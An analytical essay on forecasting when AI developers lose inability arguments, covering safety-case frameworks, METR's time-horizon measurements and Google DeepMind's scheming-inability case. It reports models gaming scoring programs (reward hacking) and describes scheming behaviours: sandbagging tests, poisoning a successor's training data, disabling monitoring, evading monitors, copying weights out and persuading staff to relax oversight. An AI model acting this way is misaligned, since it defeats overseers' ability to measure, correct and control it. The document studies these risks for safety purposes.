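# Forecasting when developers can no longer argue that AI models are incapable of harmful misaligned action

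## What an inability argument claims and how it can stop holding

An inability argument is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe because it could not cause serious harm, whatever its aims. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models make such arguments when they decide whether to use or release a model. They do so because they can test what a model is able to do, but nobody yet has a dependable way to establish its aims. Models gain abilities from one version to the next, and eventually the developer can no longer truthfully say that the dangerous ones are missing, or can no longer prove it. The date when this happens is the argument's end date.

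*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as a discrepancy between an AI system's objectives and those its developers intended. A scheming system is one that pursues its misaligned objectives covertly and strategically. A model that openly cut corners on a task would be misaligned but not scheming, while one that behaved well under observation and disabled its monitoring once it could do so without being caught would be scheming. The paper's examples of threats include a model that deliberately does badly in tests of its hacking ability and one that plants bad data in its successor's training set. Both can happen inside the developer's organisation before any customer uses the model, so an argument that covers only public release leaves out much of the danger.

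### Safety cases and the four kinds of argument

An inability argument is normally part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

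The scope of an inability argument includes a period of time. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that the developer estimate the probability of a catastrophe during a "deployment window" and show that it is below some acceptable level (their example is 0.1%). To extend the window, the developer has to repeat the assessment.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method's substance. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. AI developers tend to write their case at the end and treat a system as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. The criticism applies most strongly to inability arguments, because their evidence consists almost entirely of tests that the model failed. OpenAI has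 since moved some way towards the older practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and explain them with a robber and a diamond.

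- **Inability.** The robber is an infant who cannot walk, so the diamond needs no guard. The AI equivalent is a model that could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- **Control.** The robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. Here the developer relies on monitoring and isolation, and has to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the hands of thieves, who could run it without restrictions.
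- **Trustworthiness.** The robber is free and able, but has a firm commitment to obeying the law. The developer needs evidence that the model behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances, and that it is not merely waiting for a good moment to misbehave.
- **Deference.** The owner hires a security firm and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. In the same way, humans would accept the judgement of an AI adviser whose own trustworthiness they had already established.

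The authors expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models improved, and to reach deference only when AI systems and their surroundings had become too complex for people to assess directly. Inability arguments come first because they are the easiest to make and are very strong for weak models. But the authors rated the scalability of inability arguments as weak, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money to keep copies of itself running on the internet.

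In practice, these arguments have not replaced one another as neatly as the list suggests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes how the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight as the model gains wider access. The company therefore uses control and trustworthiness together, and the balance between them depends on the stage of development as well as on how capable the model is.

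### Inability to scheme and inability to do harm

Balesni and colleagues split the inability argument in two. They write the risk from scheming as a product:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes)

A *scheming inability* argument tries to show that the first factor is small. A *harm inability* argument accepts that the model might scheme and tries to show that the last factor is small even without safeguards. Control arguments also address the last factor, and alignment arguments address the middle one. Because the factors are multiplied, one factor close to zero is enough to make the product small. The paper uses the formula to organize the reasoning and warns that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

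Scheming, on their account, takes two steps of reasoning. The model has to realise that someone with opposing goals can influence whether it achieves its own. It then has to find and carry out a suitable response, which could be to play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change the other party's goals. They grade this ability by how easily others can detect it. A model may be able to do such reasoning only openly in the text it writes before answering, it may be able to disguise the reasoning in that text, or it may need no visible text at all. A model at the lowest grade can scheme in principle, but a competent monitor would catch it.

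Even if a model cannot scheme, a malicious person could train it to insert flaws into software, because the model would not need to come up with the idea itself. To rule this out, the developer needs a further argument, for instance that nobody has tampered with the training data.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause harm in any setting, or that it is unable to do so in one particular setting. In the authors' example, a model with superhuman powers of persuasion could not use them as a classifier with no scratchpad to reason in. The limited claim is easier to support and may well hold for longer than the absolute one, but it can stop holding when somebody gives the model a new tool, even if the model itself has not changed. Very autonomous systems might acquire such tools for themselves, which is one reason the authors doubt that lack of access alone will remain a good argument.

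### Why the last missing ability sets the date

Behind most of these arguments is a claim about a conjunction. Take an invented case. A company lets a model manage its computer systems, and fears that the model will copy its own weights to an outside server and go on running there. Suppose that this takes three abilities:

- A: getting through the company's network defences
- B: hiding the transfer from the staff who read the logs
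- C: renting a server and earning enough to keep paying for it

The model needs all three. A developer who can show that it lacks C has shown that the harm cannot happen, even if A and B are fully present, and has no need to test A and B at all. If A arrives in March, B in September and C the following June, the inability argument is available until June. The end date is the latest of the three arrival dates. (A developer whose written case rests only on tests of A loses that case in March, and has to rebuild it on B or C.)

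All this assumes that the list of abilities is right. If an employee whom the model has won over pays for the server, the model no longer needs C, and the danger begins in September. In general there are several routes to a harm, each with its own list of necessary abilities, and

end date = the earliest, over all routes, of the latest arrival date within each route.

A route that the developer overlooked can therefore only make the true date earlier. Balesni and colleagues make completeness the first assumption of any inability argument, and concede that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the same worry by comparing AI safety cases with ordinary safety engineering, where engineers usually list the hazards and the paths to them first. A scheming-inability argument skips that step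 if it starts from abilities such as stealth and never shows that every path requires them.

A forecast can also go wrong by assuming that the abilities arrive independently. Suppose each of A, B and C has an even chance of arriving by the end of next year. The chance of having all three by then is one in eight if they arrive independently, but one in two if one general improvement in the model brings all three together. The second assumption seems safer for abilities that belong to the same model and depend on the same training.

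Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming is a real conjunction of this kind. Its two members are stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that situational awareness and some of the skills underlying stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to build abilities that its argument depends on the model lacking. They recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

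### Three endings, three dates

In the example of the invented company, if A and B are already present, the inability argument depends only on C. C can be measured by the number of days the model can keep a rented server paid for without help. That figure is 4 days today and doubles every four months. The developer has judged that the harm requires 64 days, and the developer's longest test lasts 16 days.

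**The model gains the capability.** Going from 4 days to 64 takes four doublings, so at four months per doubling the model reaches the threshold in sixteen months. Clymer and colleagues note that evidence that the argument has stopped holding in this way is easy to get, since the developer only has to see the model succeed at the tasks. A developer that tests rarely may still find out late.

**The tests can no longer rule the capability out.** After eight months the model passes the 16-day test, which from then on gives the same result for a model that can manage 17 days as for one that can manage 64. The developer no longer has grounds for saying that the model is not dangerous, though passing the test does not show that it is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this distinction in the hypothetical scenario for its sketches of future safety cases, in which developers cannot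 rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, although the model may lack the ability.

A test can fail in this way before any model passes it. In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (people who play the adversary) works out strategies for causing harm and devises proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model able to carry out the strategies could also do. The developer then trains the model on demonstrations of those tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and only failure after this training counts as evidence of inability. Every step is open to doubt, and Balesni and colleagues expect the doubts to grow as models take on more complex work and become able to sandbag (underperform on purpose). One of their responses to sandbagging is to show that the model cannot do even visible scheming reasoning. Once a model can do such reasoning, developers can no longer use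 this response to defend their tests for harmful ability, so losing the argument that a model cannot scheme can hasten the loss of the argument that it cannot cause harm.

The usual protection is a margin of safety, a wide gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. Evaluators can also postpone this second ending by building harder tests: a 32-day test would give the invented company four more months. Forecasting when the tests run out therefore partly means forecasting what tests evaluators will build. This also applies to METR, a research organisation that bases its arguments on time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete.

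**The threshold proves to have been too high.** If someone later works out that a copied model could do its damage within eight days, then the argument failed when the model reached that level, after four months, although nobody knew at the time. An argument can even fail this way before the developer publishes its case. On the assumed trend, each halving of the threshold makes the argument fail one doubling time earlier.

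Barrett and colleagues raise an objection of this sort to Google DeepMind's case, which sets the threshold at stealth on a par with the most skilled humans. They cite two accidents that required no stealth, only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary checks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, an erroneous software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

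The examples are good but not conclusive. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and nobody in either company was trying to cause damage. The CrowdStrike case does show that ordinary checks can let through a single change with very large consequences, and a deliberate change that looked like a mistake would presumably have met the same checks. Thresholds for risks other than scheming are also uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but acknowledges important quantitative uncertainties, and it finds that data on biological risk are even scarcer.

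One trend has now produced three end dates, at four, eight and sixteen months. Two forecasters who name different dates may agree on every fact about the model, so forecasters need to specify which date they mean. Someone who wants to know when the danger begins needs the date when the model reaches the true capability threshold rather than the published one. A regulator or board that wants to know when the developer should stop making the claim needs the date when the tests can no longer support it, which is usually the easiest of the three to check.

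The date matters because whatever replaces the inability argument has to be ready by then. Monitoring, secure test environments and evidence of alignment all take time to build and to test against attacks. A developer that starts only when the argument stops holding will be unable to justify its model's safety until that work is done. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, warns that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible before developers can train such models. If so, developers' only remaining option is to wait. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to deploy next, and kept its largest planned run on hold, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring.

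## METR's argument from the length of tasks models can complete

In August and November 2025, METR, a non-profit, published inability arguments for two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both arguments relied on the model's time horizon and a forecast of how fast horizons would grow. METR claimed that neither these models nor the ones OpenAI was likely to build next could complete work long and difficult enough to lead to a catastrophe. Within six months of the second report, METR's newest measurements had become too uncertain to support such a claim.

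### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to measure AI ability in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. Task length is a sensible measure because, as METR explained in a 2025 summary of the paper, agents (models that act through software tools) often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

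METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five steps.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. The first suite had 170. By the count of Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, 66 of them take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 come from a set that runs from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems of at least eight hours.
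2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. (One very slow attempt influences a geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average.) Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own trial runs.
3. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and count any clear case as a failure.
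4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

If p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

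where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon lies ln 4 / b, or about 1.4 / b, doublings below h.

The two published points therefore determine the whole curve. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those lengths are 2.4 doublings apart, so b is about 0.57, and each doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by about 1.8. For a 20-hour task, the curve gives roughly a one in six chance of success. METR also had the model and an early version of it attempt two projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program for working out when and where to go stargazing, and a text-based adventure game. All ten attempts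 failed, which is consistent with the curve, although one came closer than GPT-5 had.

A model's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model may be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new recruit could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

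### The verdicts on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 was not likely to cause a catastrophe by drastically accelerating AI research, by rogue replication, or by sabotaging its developer from inside. Rogue replication is METR's term for a model obtaining the resources to run independently of humans, keeping them and evading shutdown. METR concluded the same about any model that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

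METR later recognised that this last condition was circular. An assurance that holds only as long as new models are no more than slightly better has no clear end date. In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore made its claim about the next six months.

METR first checked whether the new model was on trend. Its 50% horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the central estimate fell between the values predicted by doubling times of seven and four months. To project the trend forward, METR resampled its data many times and estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting horizon from each sample. It moved the starting point back 60 days because OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house before release. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes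 by April 2026. METR believed most ways of making such a projection would give a horizon below 20 hours.

METR claimed that a 20-hour horizon was still too short for a model to pose catastrophic risks by either of the two routes it considered, research acceleration and rogue replication, and gave reasons for each. METR did not specify the horizon at which it would start to worry.

METR's threshold for research was AI making researchers more than ten times as fast. Reviewing, understanding and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it oneself would take, at least in some areas, so a tenfold gain would need almost full automation with very little checking. METR did not expect that of models that would still fail at least half of 20-hour tasks, and probably more than a fifth of day-long ones. Rogue replication would require a model to earn and defend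 resources while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams worked against it, and METR expected this to need far more reliability than its projected models would have.

METR also drew on evidence from outside the tests, which led it to treat its benchmark as a rough upper bound on what models could do in practice. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools.

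METR's forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, for instance that OpenAI had not directly trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. METR thought the model could probably tell that it was being tested, and could not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose, though METR found no sign of this in 81 transcripts of its reasoning. That check would be less reassuring for newer models. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

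The November report also no longer covered sabotage inside the developer, apart from tampering with the evidence, because METR had found it hard to decide which kinds to include. This is a serious gap in an argument about misaligned models, because a model that writes its developer's code already has much of the access it needs for sabotage and might do lasting damage with one small change. The length of project a model can complete is weak evidence of whether it could do this.

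### The models that followed

In December 2025, a month after the report, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the upper end of the interval was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite".

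| Model | METR's estimate | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | upper end above 20 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | no reliable upper end |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 h to over 270 h | depends on the scoring of cheating |

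These results do not strictly refute METR's projection, which covered only OpenAI's models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the figure for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours, well below the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had calculated as OpenAI's worst case for April. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview exceeded that worst case before the six months were over. A forecast fitted to one developer's past models therefore gives little warning about another developer's next model.

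Part of the rise may come from the task suite, which METR (2026) enlarged in January from 170 tasks to 228. METR's chart now shows GPT-5 at about three hours, up from 2 hours 17 minutes. This difference is small compared with the growth from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview.

The worse problem was that METR could no longer tell how long a task the newest models could complete. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. When METR published the original measure, most of the tasks that determined the result took people eight hours or less. METR noted in its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, that leading models could already complete many of them and that it was building longer ones. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the number of tasks of eight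 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to set an upper limit on its estimate.

This is worse when a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, because a small error in the success rate then becomes a large error in the horizon. Opus 4.5 had a flat curve of this kind, with an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, more than three doublings below its 50% horizon. If its true success rate on five-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, and the slope of the curve stayed the same, its 50% horizon would be twice as long.

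METR's November report estimated the longest time horizon its task suite could measure by scoring a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. The estimate was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with seven faulty tasks excluded, and METR warned that this method was generous. The 20-hour threshold was therefore already beyond the range the suite could reliably measure when METR set it, so METR could not have confirmed that a model had reached it.

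By May 2026, METR could not say whether Mythos Preview's time horizon was above or below 20 hours, and it had not said that a model above 20 hours would be dangerous. The tests no longer supported its November 2025 argument, but nobody had shown that models had the harmful capability.

Longer tasks would have kept this argument usable only a little longer. In March 2026, a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks that could measure models' true time horizons through the end of the year. The staff member no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by then, because agents had already built a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

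### How cheating changes the result

Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Evaluators call this reward hacking, and METR counts it as failure. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Counting those 14 runs (about 4% of the total) as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes and also removed the seven faulty tasks, it got 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, which it still called far from concerning.

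METR reported on 26 June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The first figure puts the model slightly behind Opus 4.6. The second is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than the tasks METR had to test it on, so it is extrapolated well beyond the data. The two figures are more than four doublings apart, compared with less than half a doubling for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

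A run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption. Someone who wants the best single estimate might choose a value between the estimates that the two scoring methods give. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to allow for the higher estimate, unless there is other evidence that the model tried honestly and failed. An evaluator could get such evidence by closing the loophole and running the task again, but this takes time and works only for loopholes that somebody has noticed.

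### What METR has measured since

METR continued to assess models and published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. But it added no new models to its chart of time horizons between 8 May and mid-August, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without giving time horizons for them.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, a measure in dollars that METR proposed in July. METR compares what a human and an AI agent must each spend to achieve the same improvement, counting labour, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments. Agents tend to be cheaper for small improvements and humans for large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same.

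METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Six models then tried to improve on an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

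This measure avoids some of the problems with the time horizon, because evaluators don't need to find longer and longer tasks and the results come in degrees rather than as passes and failures. It also bears directly on one of METR's threat models, since the contest is a small piece of AI research, but it has no obvious bearing on rogue replication. Even certainty about one contest, in which people had already found most of the easy gains, would not settle how much agents could speed up research elsewhere.

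*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update METR published on 20 November 2026, keeps the time horizon and adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

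METR can use these failures to argue that models are incapable of a harm only if causing that harm requires the ability the models still lack. Drastically accelerating research probably does require some judgement about which experiments are worth running. But a model would not need to be good at designing evaluations to copy itself to a rented server.

### Whether the objections move the end date

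Most critics of the time horizon argue that it makes models look more capable than they are. If they are right, models will gain the dangerous capability later than METR's chart suggests. But the date when METR's tests could no longer rule out that capability stays the same, because a model can complete all the tasks in a test suite whether or not they are realistic.

Witkin gives the most detailed criticism of METR's tasks. They can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, seldom penalize a single mistake and take place in environments that don't change. METR's researchers had already listed these differences from real work and graded the tasks by "messiness". No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. That figure covers models only up to early 2025, so it doesn't show how well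 current models do, but the gap it points to between benchmark performance and practical work does exist. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

METR largely agrees with this objection. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and denies that an eight-hour horizon means that AI can automate jobs. The objection is a reason to expect danger later only for someone who had read the horizon as a measure of real work, which METR had not. METR judged a 20-hour horizon to be safe partly because agents do worse outside the tests, so adjusting its conclusion for that gap again would count it twice.

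Witkin also criticises the data. About a third of the tasks in METR's main source have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Memorisation would inflate the horizon unevenly, so this possibility makes the forecast date later and less certain. METR timed about three people per task, recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid by the hour. Hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly, although METR also paid bonuses for speed. Slow human times would make a model's horizon look longer than it is.

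There is also an error in the opposite direction, because METR leaves out failed human attempts, and a task that some people could not finish is harder than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, a little over one doubling. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. On this evidence, the poor human data mostly widen the range of dates in both directions.

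Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely got harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth up to 2024 therefore took less improvement in ability than it seemed to, and a forecast based on it may predict growth that is too fast. But the horizons that matter for METR's argument are above 30 minutes, where Fithian found the relationship close to METR's assumption, and the results of early 2026 show no sign of a slowdown there. I think this is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates and make the central estimate slightly later.

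Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success rate because a worker who fails half the time is not reliable, and METR's suite still had plenty of room to measure horizons at 80%. Both points are true, and a rule-out test based on the 80% horizon would have lasted longer, since Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours. Whether it would have been the right test depends on the harm. If a model can try again after each failure without anyone noticing, it may need only one success, so even 50% is a demanding standard. But a model that can't continue once it is caught needs to be far more reliable than 80%. Marcus's objection therefore delays the date when developers can no longer rule out harm in the second case, but may bring it forward in the first.

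In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compares the horizon with agents' work inside AI companies. Using figures released by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

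Part of that gap comes from a difference in units. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a substantial gap, of three or four times. But the unit matters only if the danger threshold and the measured horizons use different ones, and METR's 20-hour threshold and its measured horizons were both based on how long newcomers take.

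The claim about growth is less secure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of the newer figures, shows success on tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The 80% horizon can stay flat while a model improves on longer tasks. In METR's data, the 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon went from 26 minutes to 27. A few months later, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was several times as long. The four months of slow growth inside OpenAI could be a similar pause.

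Naam's evidence moves the date later for research acceleration because it comes from the work in question. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about twenty months at one doubling every four months. But METR's study of Anthropic earlier in November put progress there at very roughly twice its former pace, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

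His evidence is weaker for the other harms. OpenAI's success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models, so an average over research tasks is a poor guide to any particular skill. Breaking into a computer is also more like METR's tasks than like research, because the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. And the companies' figures come from everyday use, with whatever instructions a busy researcher gives the agents. An inability argument needs an estimate of the most a model could do, and everyday success rates can only be a lower bound on that.

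## Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 could not scheme

METR's November 2025 report left out most of the ways a model could sabotage its own developer. Google DeepMind had addressed that danger six months earlier, in a safety case for models that work inside the company. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues made the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They presented it as a diagram of claims and released the tests behind it so that outsiders could check each step.

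### The premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model needs both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight. Phuong and colleagues divide situational awareness into three components: knowing facts about language models and how developers usually deploy and oversee them, using those facts to pursue an objective in the current situation, and seeking new information about the deployment and its oversight. They were concerned that a model might sabotage the code it writes, the research it assists with, or the decisions people make on its advice.

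Google DeepMind defends the claim about stealth by comparing AI agents with employees. It says that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. If Google oversees its agents at least as closely, and if agents resemble people in the relevant respects, an agent would have to be as good at concealment as those employees to do the same. For the claim about situational awareness, Google DeepMind appeals to expert consensus, citing Cotra (2022) and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024).

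An inability argument is supposed to hold without oversight, but Google's comparison with employees relies on it. The infant in Clymer and colleagues' example needs no guard, while on Google's argument Gemini is harmless only as long as people check its work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, concludes that what Google called an inability case was in fact a control case. The argument could therefore stop holding without any change in the model, for instance if Google let agents change its software with less review. Phuong and colleagues raised this doubt themselves, noting that people might be unable to properly review large volumes of AI-written code and that economic pressure might lead a developer to oversee agents less strictly than staff.

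Because the second premise requires only one ability to be missing, the argument should hold until a model has both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reject this reasoning. They argue that a stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do harm if somebody put the relevant facts in its prompt. A model with situational awareness but little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or work with people who approved of what it was doing. They recommend that the developer show that both abilities are missing. Their version of the argument would fail once a model had either ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had one of them to some degree.

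### The tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores

Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, and then alter or delete the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor misses it. A third is a long strategic task that requires both planning and concealment. In the decision sabotage test, the model tries to sway a person's decision without the person noticing, and the models tested succeeded 35% to 56% of the time.

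The eleven situational awareness tests are much more alike. The model works as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to its own source code and settings. In nine of them, it has to realise that it cannot finish the task until it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance as "moderate" on stealth and poor on situational awareness. In 50 trials, the model had no successes on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Google concluded that it had reached neither of two "instrumental reasoning" levels. A model reaches the lower level when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches the higher level when Google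 still cannot rule this out with people monitoring its outputs, including its scratchpad. Because the levels depend on what Google can rule out, a harmless model could reach one if the tests became uninformative.

The conclusion depended mostly on the awareness tests. A moderate result on stealth is weak support for the claim that a model falls well short of the best humans. Phuong and colleagues also cautioned against relying heavily on their human baselines, which were few and noisy. On two of the five stealth tests, the model outperformed the humans.

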